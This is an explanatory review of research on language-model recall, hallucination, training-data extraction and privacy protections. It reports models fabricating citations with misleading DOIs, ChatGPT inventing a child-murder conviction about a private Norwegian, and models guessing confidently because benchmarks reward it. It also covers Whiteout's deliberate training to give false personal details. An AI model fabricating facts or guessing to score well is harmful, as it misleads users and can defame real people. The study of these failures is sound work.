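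The best models now recall much rarer facts than earlier models did. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 1,094 questions based on web pages that standard quality filters remove from training data. The questions cover facts on which sources disagree. For example, one page gives Mother Teresa's birthday as 26 August 1910 and another as 27 August. An answer failed if it contained neither documented version, or if it added a wrong one. Qwen3.5-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, failed on 81% of the questions, while the three best models failed on 2–3%.

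However, no model gave both versions more than 52.4% of the time. Models failed outright less often when more web pages supported the more common version, and they gave both versions more often when more pages supported the rarer one. Even these facts are not as rare as singletons, because Pan and colleagues kept a question only if authoritative sources such as Wikipedia supported both answers.

### A formula for recall

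Smith and colleagues asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from energy, with 8.6 million published works, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. These counts come from OpenAlex, a public index of research, and stand in for each topic's frequency in the training data. An automated service compared the title, authors, year and other details of 8,913 references with real publications. The researchers multiplied the resulting score by a relevance score to get a quality score between 0 and 1.

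They then fitted a formula to 16 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters:

quality = σ(1.48 · log₁₀ P + 0.46 · log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of works on the topic. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

For a model with 405 billion parameters and the topic of climate change, with 1.2 million works, the size term is 3.86 and the topic term is 2.80. Subtracting 5.19 leaves 1.47, which gives a quality of 0.81. For rural school dropout prevention, the topic term is only 0.69, and the predicted quality falls to 0.35. The formula gives these values for other sizes:

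| Parameters | Climate change (1.2 million works) | Rural school dropout prevention (32 works) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| 1.6 trillion | 0.91 | 0.56 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and was not among the 16 fitted models, provides a check on the last row. It scored 0.90 on climate change, almost exactly as predicted, but only 0.43 on rural school dropout prevention. Unlike the fitted models, it uses only some of its parameters for each token, and Smith and colleagues found that models of this type generally score below the formula's predictions. Using the published coefficients, a model would need about 33 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rare topic, though Smith and colleagues put the figure at about 50 trillion.

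Model size matters far more than topic in this formula. Having ten times as many parameters improves quality as much as having about 1,600 times as many works on the topic. Size alone explains 42% of the variation in quality, and the number of works explains another 18%. Much of the rest reflects differences in training, since models of the same size can differ in quality by up to 0.23.

The effect of topic also combines a topic's rarity with the number of papers a model can choose from. On climate change, a model can pick the ten papers it has stored best from more than a million, whereas on the rarest topic it has to find ten out of 32. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their count reflects both how often a topic comes up and how many distinct facts it contains.

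Citation counts provide a second test, because highly cited papers appear in many reference lists. The real papers that Llama 3.1 8B listed had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version, so the larger model could recall less famous work. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) reports that in 100 computer science references from GPT-4.1, accuracy rose with citation count, and the details were almost word-perfect above about 1,000 citations.

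### What models invent when they lack a reference

Smith and colleagues told the models to provide the list without commentary, which discouraged any admission that they lacked ten references. The automated service could verify only 22 of the 215 references that Llama 3.2 1B gave. On political science, the model listed Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* eight times with different years, and only one other work. Across 236 references, Qwen3 8B used only 62 first-author surnames, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics. Models of every size also cited real papers with some details wrong.

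Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, compared topics within one field. In June 2025 they had GPT-4o write two short literature reviews on each of three mental disorders, then searched for all 176 cited works. For depression, which has a large literature, 6% of the references were fabricated. The rate was 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder, both of which are less studied. Among the references to real works, 64% were fully correct for depression and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder.

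GPT-4o gave 33 of the fabricated references a DOI, the code that identifies a publication online. In 21 cases the code was valid but belonged to an unrelated article, so a reader who checked only that the link worked would have been misled.

Narrowing the topic of a review had no consistent effect on how often GPT-4o fabricated references. For binge eating disorder, it fabricated 46% of references in a review of digital treatments and 17% in a general overview, but for body dysmorphic disorder, the general overview had the higher rate. The exact percentages are uncertain because each comes from a single review.

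Smith and colleagues found that larger models did better and that models failed first on less-cited papers. These results fit Kalai and Vempala's suggestion that models invent references partly because their capacity is limited.

### Stored answers that a model does not give

A model can answer a question wrongly because it lacks the fact or because it has stored the fact but cannot recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* separates the two cases using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, the researchers gave a model the article's text up to the point where the fact appears, typically about 100 words, and had it supply the missing name or date. To test recall, they asked about the same fact without the article, in both directions. A model may tell a user where Oasis played their first gig but be unable to say which famous band first played at the Boardwalk club.

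GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them without step-by-step reasoning, and 11–12% with it. Small models more often had not stored the fact at all. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while recall failures became more common.

Rarity mainly affected recall in the best models. The researchers compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth:

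| Gemini-3-Pro | Rare facts | Popular facts |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Recalled without reasoning, if stored | 63.3% | 84.6% |

Multiplying the rows gives the share of facts the model could recall directly, which was about 60% for rare facts and 84% for popular ones. If the model had stored rare facts as often as popular ones but recalled them no better, the share for rare facts would have risen only to 63%. Reasoning improved recall by 20 points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones.

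The test counted a fact as stored if the model succeeded on either of two tasks, but as recalled only if the model correctly answered all four differently worded questions about it. This makes failures of recall look more common. The result also may not hold for singletons, because even a seldom-viewed Wikipedia page is likely to be better represented in training data than an obituary in a local newspaper.

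Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, searched the internal states of models for the right answers to questions the models had answered wrongly. They studied 13 models with up to 14 billion parameters, using questions from Mallen and colleagues' collection. A model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can translate each layer's state into scores for possible next tokens. Ruscio and Thompson called an answer readable if, in the middle layers, its first token scored higher than the first tokens of up to eight wrong answers of the same type, such as other birthplaces.

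In the eight models studied most closely, the right answer was readable in 23–43% of failures, depending on the model and the decoding method. A decoder trained on scrambled labels found the right answer in 10–15% of failures, so some of these cases are probably due to chance. All three decoding methods agreed on only 10–16% of failures.

The clearest evidence that the facts are stored comes from questions that a model answered correctly with one prompt format and incorrectly with another. Ruscio and Thompson copied the model's internal state from the successful attempt into the failed one, shortly before the final layers. The correct first token then ranked first in 56–89% of cases, compared with at most 12% when they copied the state from a question about a different fact. The comparisons used only 18 to 45 prompt pairs per model.

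Artificially strengthening the right answer at the last step put the right token first in 83–92% of failures, but the complete answer was right in only 30–38%. This does not prove that the model had stored the fact, because the method requires knowing the right answer in advance and worked at least as well when the answer had not been readable.

These failures have different consequences for honesty. A model that never stored a woman's birthday has no grounds for giving any date, so it should abstain. If a model stored the right date but gives another, it could have answered truthfully. Abstaining would avoid the falsehood but leave the stored date unused, whereas reasoning or a differently worded question may help the model recall it.

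Neither failure is necessarily a lie, because an answer that can be read from a model may not be a belief, as Ruscio and Thompson warn. A wrong answer also doesn't show that a private fact is safe, because the model may still produce the fact when given the text that came before it.

The theorems about singletons and capacity do not cover failures of recall, so real models can make more errors about rare facts than the theorems require.

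### Questions about things that do not exist

Researchers can be confident that a model has no stored answer to recall when the subject is invented. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, invented 62,411 terms and names by recombining parts of real ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival". They kept only those with no match in Dolma, a public collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens. They then asked models whether each thing existed, what it meant, and when and where it originated. They counted any response other than an abstention as a hallucination.

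Models hallucinated less when the question left open whether the thing existed. On average, six widely used open models hallucinated on 16% of questions about existence and 33% of questions about meaning. The gap was wider for GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI reasoning model, at its low reasoning setting. It wrongly accepted invented names in about 5% of questions about existence, but when asked where the invented things were located or had happened, it supplied a place for 80% of them.

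The six models also differed widely, from 7% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73% for Gemma 3 12B. Larger models were not always better. When asked what invented terms meant, Llama 3 hallucinated 26% of the time with 8 billion parameters and 51% with 70 billion. Recall of real references, by contrast, improved fairly steadily with size. A larger model may have stored more facts without becoming better at recognizing which ones it lacks.

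Jung and Gonen also tested real concepts that occur at most 15 times in Dolma, and common ones that occur at least 500 times. Across models and question types, abstention on invented concepts correlated strongly with abstention on rare ones (0.76) but weakly with abstention on common ones (0.32). Models seem to treat a rare subject much like one that doesn't exist. A model that makes things up about invented subjects therefore probably does so about rare real ones too, while a cautious model may abstain on facts it has stored. Llama 3.1 8B, which hallucinated least, also abstained relatively often on common concepts.

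A phrase can be meaningful even if it never appears in Dolma. One of the invented terms is "levamisole dermatitis", which a doctor could sensibly interpret as skin inflammation caused by the drug levamisole. Some of the answers that Jung and Gonen count as hallucinations may therefore be reasonable interpretations.

### Singleton rates in scientific data

Kalai and Vempala's theorem predicts more falsehoods when more of the facts in the training data appear only once. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) tested a related prediction on real scientific data in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*. They point out that a model can make a discovery only by stating something outside its training data, which is also how hallucinations arise.

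The original theorem treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true. Uzunoglu and colleagues instead assume that some unseen statements are plausible candidates, each with a probability between α and β of being true. For every false candidate a model states, it states on average between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β) true ones. This ratio is 1 to 1 if half the candidates are true, and 1 true to 364 false for the birthdays of people absent from the data.

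The researchers fine-tuned two open models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B, on 10,000 known materials at a time. They counted a material as a singleton if no other material in the set consisted of the same chemical elements, and varied the share of singletons from 0 to 100%. They then gave the models the elements, properties and structure of materials that entered the database later, and asked for the exact formulas. The more singletons the training set contained, the more formulas the models got right. A similar test on DNA sequences gave the same result.

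When gpt-oss-20b had to propose materials held back from the same version of the database, both its correct and its false proposals increased with the singleton rate. Some of the proposals counted as false may be valid alternatives, because the researchers accepted only the recorded formula.

Miao and Kearns's experiments did not show whether singletons mattered or only the number of different items in the data. To separate the two, Uzunoglu and colleagues held the number of element combinations at 5,000 and varied the singleton rate from 0 to 40%. Discoveries still increased with the singleton rate, but they do not report in the main text whether falsehoods did. Training the model on the data three or five times made it less well calibrated, and the benefit of singletons disappeared.

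The researchers set the singleton rates themselves during fine-tuning, so the experiment does not measure the singleton rate of any released model's pretraining data. The results support the direction of the effect the theory predicts, but we cannot use them to estimate how many of ChatGPT's errors about people come from facts missing from its training data.

### True and false details about a private person

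In 2024, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has no public profile and has never been accused of a crime, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to the complaint that the privacy organization noyb (2025) filed on his behalf with Norway's data protection authority, ChatGPT generated a false account in which he had been sentenced to 21 years in prison for killing two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, and trying to kill his third. In this account, the two boys had been found dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020.

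Some details in the answer were true. Holmen comes from Trondheim and has three sons, and noyb reports that the age difference in the invented story was very close to the real one. These details could make the rest more believable to anyone who knows him.

The evidence does not establish that the answer mixed stored facts with invention, although it looks that way. A model could guess from Holmen's name that he was Norwegian, and could then guess Trondheim because it is one of Norway's largest cities. Silicon UK's *Norwegian Man Files Complaint After ChatGPT Claims He Murdered Children* reports that Holmen entered the question among a series of other prompts, which might have contained some of the information. The news site The Decoder notes that the source of the true details remains unclear.

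The complaint argues that OpenAI violated the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which requires personal data to be accurate. It asks the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model, and suggests a fine. It acknowledges that ChatGPT can now search the web, which may make the same answer less likely.

### What frequency estimates leave out

Outsiders cannot check how often Holmen's name appeared in ChatGPT's training data, and the same secrecy limits most research on released models. Smith and colleagues had no access to the training data of any model they tested. Researchers instead count publications, citations, page views or web documents. Page views, for instance, measure how many people read about a subject rather than how many wrote about it. Developers also filter some sources and repeat others, so even an accurate count of web pages may differ from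 what a model saw. One model that Jung and Gonen tested, OLMo-7B, was trained on Dolma, the same collection they used for their counts, but such cases are uncommon.

None of these measures identifies singletons. A topic with 32 publications may still come up thousands of times in the training data, and a famous person's biography may contain a detail that appears only once.

Rare subjects can also be harder to learn for other reasons. Badhe and colleagues describe how they often involve less widely used languages, specialized fields, underrepresented cultures and older history. Programs that split text into tokens also tend to break unfamiliar names into many pieces, which makes the names harder to learn. A model may therefore remember a person with a common English name more easily than someone mentioned equally often whose name comes from a language that is scarce in the data.

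Smith and colleagues used only English data. This removes one of these differences, but it also means their formula may not apply to other languages. They add that showing a causal effect would require training models while varying a concept's frequency independently of model size. The experiments on invented biographies did this, but with much smaller models.

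## What can be extracted from models, and what privacy protection costs in accuracy

Models can leak private details that ordinary questions do not bring out, and researchers measure this leakage in two ways. An extraction test checks whether a model can reproduce the rest of a training passage when given the start. A membership test checks whether the training data included a text the tester already has. Membership alone can be sensitive, for example if the data came from a clinic's patient records.

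Researchers use a membership test to judge whether a text was in a model's training data. They examine the probabilities that the model gives to the text's tokens. A model tends to give higher probabilities to text from its training data than to similar text from elsewhere, especially at the tokens that are hardest to guess. The result is meaningful only when compared with results for texts that were not in the training data.

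Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, recovered hundreds of training passages from OpenAI's GPT-2, including names, phone numbers and email addresses. Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2023) found that models reproduce more of their training text word for word when the model is larger, the text is repeated more often in the training data, or the prompt is longer. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) estimated that an outsider could extract at least 0.852% of the training data of the 2023 model behind ChatGPT, according to Feldman and colleagues. The extractable text included personal addresses.

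### Whole books in open-weight models

Such averages can hide large differences between texts. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers used for training. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50:

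p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Here p₁ is the probability of the first correct token, p₂ that of the second given the first, and so on. Even if the model gives every correct token a probability of 90%, p is only about 0.5%. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, or one success in 1,000 attempts. They repeated the calculation every ten characters through each book.

Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, but effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. Given the first few words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, it generated a nearly perfect copy of the whole book. The table gives the share of two books that lay within passages a model had at least a 1% probability of generating.

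| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

All three models had trained on both books. Cooper and colleagues chose half of their 200 books deliberately, partly because they suspected models would memorize popular books better, since other sources repeat text from them.

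Control tests make chance an unlikely explanation. In a novel published in 2025, after Llama 3.1's training data ended, only the copyright notice and well-known quotations came near the 0.1% threshold. Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, could reproduce only famous quotations from one Books3 title, such as verses from the King James Bible.

### Why extraction mostly finds repeated text

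These results seem to conflict with Feldman's theorem, which implies that a near-optimal learner must memorize singletons. Extraction mostly recovers text that appeared many times in the training data.

Part of the explanation is that the theorem and the tests concern different kinds of memorization. Adding copies of a text to the training data lowers each copy's label memorization score but makes the text easier for the model to recite. If the data contain many copies of *1984*, each copy has a score near zero even though the model can recite the book.

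Longer text is also harder to extract. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 90%, it produces a three-token birthday 73% of the time, but a 50-token passage from an obituary only 0.5% of the time. But memorization is harder to test for with short facts, because a model with no information about a person still gets one birthday in 365 right by luck.

A model can also store information that nobody can recover by querying it. Suppose training on an obituary raises the probability of one of its 50-token passages from 10⁻⁵⁰ to 10⁻²⁰. The model then holds about 100 bits of information about that passage, but someone sampling from it would need around 10²⁰ attempts to generate the passage. Those 100 bits count toward the lower bounds on excess memorization even though an extraction test would fail to recover the passage.

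Real models also memorize less than the learner in the theorem. After seeing a passage once, the model that Huang and colleagues tested could reproduce only short stretches of it, and models with limited capacity may not store the rarest facts. Some singletons don't leak because the model never learned them, but it then gets questions about them wrong.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered strings from GPT-2 that occurred in only one document of its training data. But even one of their rarest examples, a string of 87 characters, occurred ten times within its document. Kandpal and colleagues found that models reproduce passages that occur once in the training data far less often than repeated ones, but there are so many such passages that even a low rate could expose many people. Experiments on books can't establish that rate, because nobody knows how often each passage occurred in the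 training data. Membership tests do little better than guessing on passages that occur only once.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Passing today's tests does not rule out better attacks later. Differential privacy offers a guarantee that holds for every possible attack. A training procedure A has this property if, for any two training sets S and S′ that differ in one record, and for any set T of possible trained models,

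Pr[A(S) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(S′) ∈ T] + δ

ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of any outcome, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for exceptions. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. With ε = 2, any outcome is at most about 7.4 times as probable with the record as without it. So if someone starts out 50% confident that a record was in the training data, examining the model can raise their confidence to at most about 88% (odds of 7.4 to 1).

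The guarantee limits label memorization directly. Let p be the probability that a model gives the right label when trained with an example, and q the probability when trained without it. Then p can be at most e^ε · q + δ, so

mem = p − q ≤ (e^ε − 1) · q + δ

Since q is at most 1, Feldman can cap any memorization score at e^ε − 1 + δ. He shows that this cap holds even for a much weaker form of privacy, which protects only the labels and only the model's prediction for a single input. The cap adds no restriction once ε exceeds about 0.7, because a memorization score can't be higher than 1 anyway. But q is small for facts that are hard to guess, so the limit on those is much stricter. A model trained without the obituary gets the woman's birthday right once in 365 times. If it is trained with the obituary at ε = 2, it can be right at most 7.4 times in 365, or 2% of the time.

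The protection weakens quickly with repetition. If a fact occurs in several records, the guarantee for all of them together has an ε equal to the sum of the individual ones. The formula gives these upper limits on how often a model can state a birthday correctly, ignoring δ:

| ε | One record | Two records | Three records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 0.7% | 2.0% | 5.5% |
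| 2 | 2.0% | 15% | no limit |
| 8 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

Differential privacy with a small ε prevents a model from learning facts that appear only once in its training data, while still allowing it to learn common facts. This is why it reduces accuracy on long-tailed data.

### The cost in accuracy

To train a model privately, developers limit how far each example can move the parameters in one step, then add random noise to the combined change. Feldman cites an early comparison by Papernot and colleagues on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The same type of model was 82.7% accurate with privacy and 92.8% accurate without it. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, accuracy was 98% with privacy and 99.2% without it. Privacy more than doubled the error rate in both cases, but accuracy fell by far fewer points on MNIST, which hardly has a long tail.

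Some groups lose more accuracy than others. An ε of about 1.8 reduces accuracy as much as the cap on memorization scores in Feldman's ten-class example, where the smaller group lost more. More varied groups also lose more. With 50,000 examples in each case, accuracy falls by 1.5 percentage points for 5,000 subpopulations and 3.1 points for 25,000. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found such unequal losses in models trained with differential privacy. Feldman suggests that developers could balance the losses by using different privacy settings for different groups. The groups that lose the most accuracy would then get the weakest protection, which he considers acceptable only if the gain in accuracy justifies the added risk.

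For language models, the main example of private pretraining is VaultGemma, a Google model with 1 billion parameters. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues trained it with ε of at most 2 (*VaultGemma*, 2025). They prompted it with the beginnings of about a million training passages and detected no memorization, even when they counted near-copies. Every earlier and later Gemma model trained without privacy protection reproduced some passages.

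VaultGemma correctly answered 11.2% of the questions in TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 39.8% for the similarly sized Gemma 3 1B and 6.0% for a GPT-2 model from 2019. The gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 1B was much smaller on SIQA, a multiple-choice test of social common sense, where they scored 46.2% and 49.3%. We would expect this pattern if privacy protection mainly keeps a model from learning particular facts. But Gemma 3 also benefited from a newer training method, so privacy protection may not explain the whole gap.

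VaultGemma's guarantee applies to sequences of 1,024 tokens, not to people. The developers included some documents up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate record. For someone mentioned in one of those documents, the guarantee can be as weak as ε = 14, which sets no limit on how well the model can learn their birthday. For such documents, the fact that tests detected no memorization is therefore better evidence than the guarantee.

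Sinha and colleagues described VaultGemma as the largest open-weight model trained privately from the start. A year later, *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) still used it to study private pretraining. DeepSeek-V3 has about 600 times as many parameters as VaultGemma.

Ramesh and colleagues also measured how often a fact must appear in training for a model to learn it under differential privacy. They trained GPT-2 for 15 passes on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. Without privacy, the pretrained model learned facts that appeared once per pass. With ε = 30, it needed 60 appearances per pass, or 900 in total. With ε of 13 or less, it learned none of the facts, however often they appeared. A model trained from random parameters did worse than the pretrained one.

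The noise thus did more damage than the formal limit requires, since ε = 30 would allow a model to memorize almost any short fact completely. But the experiment used only 30 facts, and private training works best with very large datasets and batches. The exact thresholds may therefore not apply to a model like VaultGemma, which processed about half a million sequences per training step.

### Removing recitation from a finished model

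Removing duplicates before training reduces verbatim copying, but developers can't do that to a model they have already trained. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, instead switched off some of a trained model's attention heads, the units that make up its attention layers. They switched off 729 of the 1,200 heads in a version of GPT-2, after searching for heads it could lose without predicting Wikipedia text any worse. The number of training passages that the model reproduced from a 32-token prompt fell by 91.5%, from 5,540 to 473.

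Switching off the chosen heads reduced the model's recitation and improved its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 10.1 to 9.2 on Wikipedia text. Part of this improvement may come from choosing the heads on the same type of text as the test. Switching off the same number of heads at random reduced recitation even further but raised perplexity to 147, which made the model nearly useless, so the choice of heads matters.

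Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro measured the remaining ability with perplexity and with LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. Both are general language scores that barely change when rare facts are lost. Ramesh and colleagues found a similar mismatch in private models, which often had lower perplexity than ordinary models on the same topics but made more false statements about them.

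The method may also hide passages without erasing them. The pruned GPT-2 still favored its top-ranked word much more strongly on memorized passages than on others. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro warn that reciting fewer passages does not guarantee privacy, because longer prompts or repeated sampling might still recover the text.

*Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (Zhang, Shang and Li, 2026) describes a more selective approach. It compares the probability a model gives each token with the probability given by a reference model that has had less exposure to the text. In 12 combinations of models and datasets, the tenth of tokens where the model's advantage was largest accounted for 30–89% of its total advantage over the reference. The method corrects the model's internal state only where it resembles the state at such tokens.

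Their example shows why this could affect factual recall. In a sentence giving Alice's phone number, both models can predict the word "is", and only the digits, which are the fact itself, stand out. A historical figure's date of birth would stand out in the same way, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a high score at a single token can reflect legitimate learning. To protect Alice's number without losing useful dates, a developer needs some other way to decide which facts are private.

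### Whether a protected model abstains or invents

If protection keeps a model from learning a private detail, the model can abstain or make one up. The experiments by Ramesh and colleagues come closest to a direct test. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including some on AI and science that were newer than its original training data. They then gave it the titles of these newer articles, had it write the text, and used another model to check each claim against the original. The percentages are the average shares of claims that the original article supported:

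| GPT-J | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

All the differences between private and ordinary fine-tuning were statistically significant except at ε = 16 on articles about AI. Human readers who compared 30 articles on AI topics also found fewer supported claims from the private model. The gap was larger for VaultGemma, with 39.5% of its science claims supported, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. It did no better than an old GPT-2 model that had never seen the articles.

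The private models wrote false claims instead of leaving out what they had failed to learn. One reason may be that privacy noise spreads a model's probability over more possible words, including wrong ones. But the private versions of GPT-J were about as accurate as the model had been before fine-tuning, so privacy mostly prevented an improvement rather than adding errors. The task also required an article on every topic, which gave the models little opportunity to abstain. Ramesh and colleagues did not train the models to express uncertainty or refuse, though they think this could reduce the conflict.

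The definition of differential privacy suggests that such training could work, though the model would answer fewer questions. Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the probability of any output, including "I don't know". With ε = 2, a model that abstains on 99% of people absent from its training data must also abstain on at least about 93% of those who appear in one record. It can't reliably tell the two groups apart, because that would amount to a membership test. A private model can therefore be honest about people who are rare in its training data, but only by abstaining on nearly all of them.

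Unlearning, which tries to remove particular information from a finished model, raises the same choice between having the model abstain and letting it invent an answer. Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say*, point out that milder methods suppress the right answer and strengthen a substitute, so a model that should forget that Einstein was a physicist may call him a dancer. They also criticize a standard measure of success that rewards a model for behaving as if it had never seen the data, because such a model may well make something up when it would be better to refuse. Their own method reduces the model's attention to the words that carry the fact, aiming to make it omit the fact instead of replacing it.

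In *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026), Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues protect a person's birthday, email or home address by deliberately training the model to state a false one. About ten invented sentences per fact were usually enough. None of the seven models tested revealed the protected details, even when the questioner rejected each answer and asked for another. After the training, a membership test no longer detected the real details, but it did detect the false ones.

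Ha and colleagues argue that an attacker who gets around a refusal can still find the real detail, because it remains in the model. They also trained models to refuse, which protected every detail but severely harmed performance on other tasks. Llama 3.2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 0.71 to 0.02. Whiteout left that score unchanged.

This comparison puts refusal at a disadvantage, because the models trained to refuse saw no examples of questions they should still answer. Results from Tan and colleagues suggest how much this omission can matter. When they used a simple unlearning method to make a model forget some invented authors, its accuracy on other invented authors fell to 23%. When they also trained it on an equal amount of material it was meant to keep, accuracy was 68%, 2 points below the original level.

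Whiteout protects privacy by making models give false details, such as a made-up birthday. More than 80% of the protected models' answers matched the planted detail exactly, so a user who checks an answer by asking again will usually get the same false one.

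## Tests of models that may decline to answer or look a fact up

A model that lacks a fact could abstain instead of making something up, but most tests don't reward abstaining. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of guessing someone's birthday correctly. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns 0, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice on a test that marks every response right or wrong and counts abstentions as wrong, because at least one answer has some chance of being right.

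A penalty for errors changes this. If a right answer earns 1 point, a false one costs L points and abstaining earns 0, a guess with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p)L on average. It pays only if

p > t = L/(1 + L)

With a penalty of 1 point for a false answer, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and the 10% guess loses 0.8 points on average. Penalties of 3 and 9 raise the threshold to 75% and 90%. For a blind guess at a birthday, any penalty above 1/364 makes abstaining the better choice. A test can create the same incentive without deducting points by giving t points for abstaining and none for a false answer.

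Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. It uses language models to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. A reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so even WildBench may score a made-up answer above an admission of uncertainty. Developers use such scores to choose data, architectures and training methods. Kalai and colleagues therefore doubt that adding a few hallucination tests will help much, and want to change how the main tests are scored.

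The argument is weaker when someone can check an answer before relying on it. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that compares AI models, points out that in programming, an attempt that might fail can still be useful, but that a model should never make up a fact.

### What happens when a model knows the scoring rule

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as when the Mexican politician Santa Anna was vice president. Kalai and colleagues gave it to two OpenAI models, first without mentioning the scoring and then with instructions to make their best guess because only correct answers earn credit.

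| Model | Correct | False | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without the note, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gives nearly four times as many false answers. A penalty of only about 0.08 points per error would reverse the ranking. With the note, GPT-5-mini has higher accuracy too, so it had previously declined some questions it could answer.

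The main experiment tested four leading models of late 2025 with a simple method for reducing errors. The model answers a question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The following figures are for questions that did not mention the scoring rule. The shares of false answers are calculated from the scores that Kalai and colleagues report with and without a penalty.

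| Model | Correct | False | Correct with check | False with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed more false answers than correct ones from every model, but it lowered accuracy each time, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it.

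Kalai and colleagues then stated the scoring rule in each question, with thresholds that correspond to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. With the rule stated, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. At a penalty of 1, the gains ranged from 3 points for Claude Opus 4.5 to 12 for GPT-5.

With no penalty, models were told never to abstain, so the second step was instead to choose the better of the two answers, which gained only 1 or 2 points. This shows that a developer can benefit from the second answer under either rule, but not that abstaining ever improves accuracy.

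The check is worthwhile even when the model isn't told the rule. With an unstated penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's score from 5 to 28 points out of 100. Telling the model the rule also lets it adjust its own behavior. Grok 4 scored 2 points when it wasn't told about the penalty and 22 when it was, a gain about as large as the one from the check alone.

The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. With a penalty of 9, a model should answer only if it is more than 90% likely to be right, but a score below zero means that fewer than 90% of its answers were right. The models either overestimated their chances or failed to apply the rule, and we can't tell which from the scores.

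### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis runs a test that penalizes errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test's 6,000 questions, which cover 42 topics and come from academic and industry sources. When the firm launched the test in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a false answer to a difficult question than a correct one.

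The firm's "hallucination rate" is the number of false answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined or answered only in part. Readers can easily mistake it for the share of all answers that are false. If a model gets 70% of the questions right, a rate of 59% means it gave false answers to about 18% of all questions.

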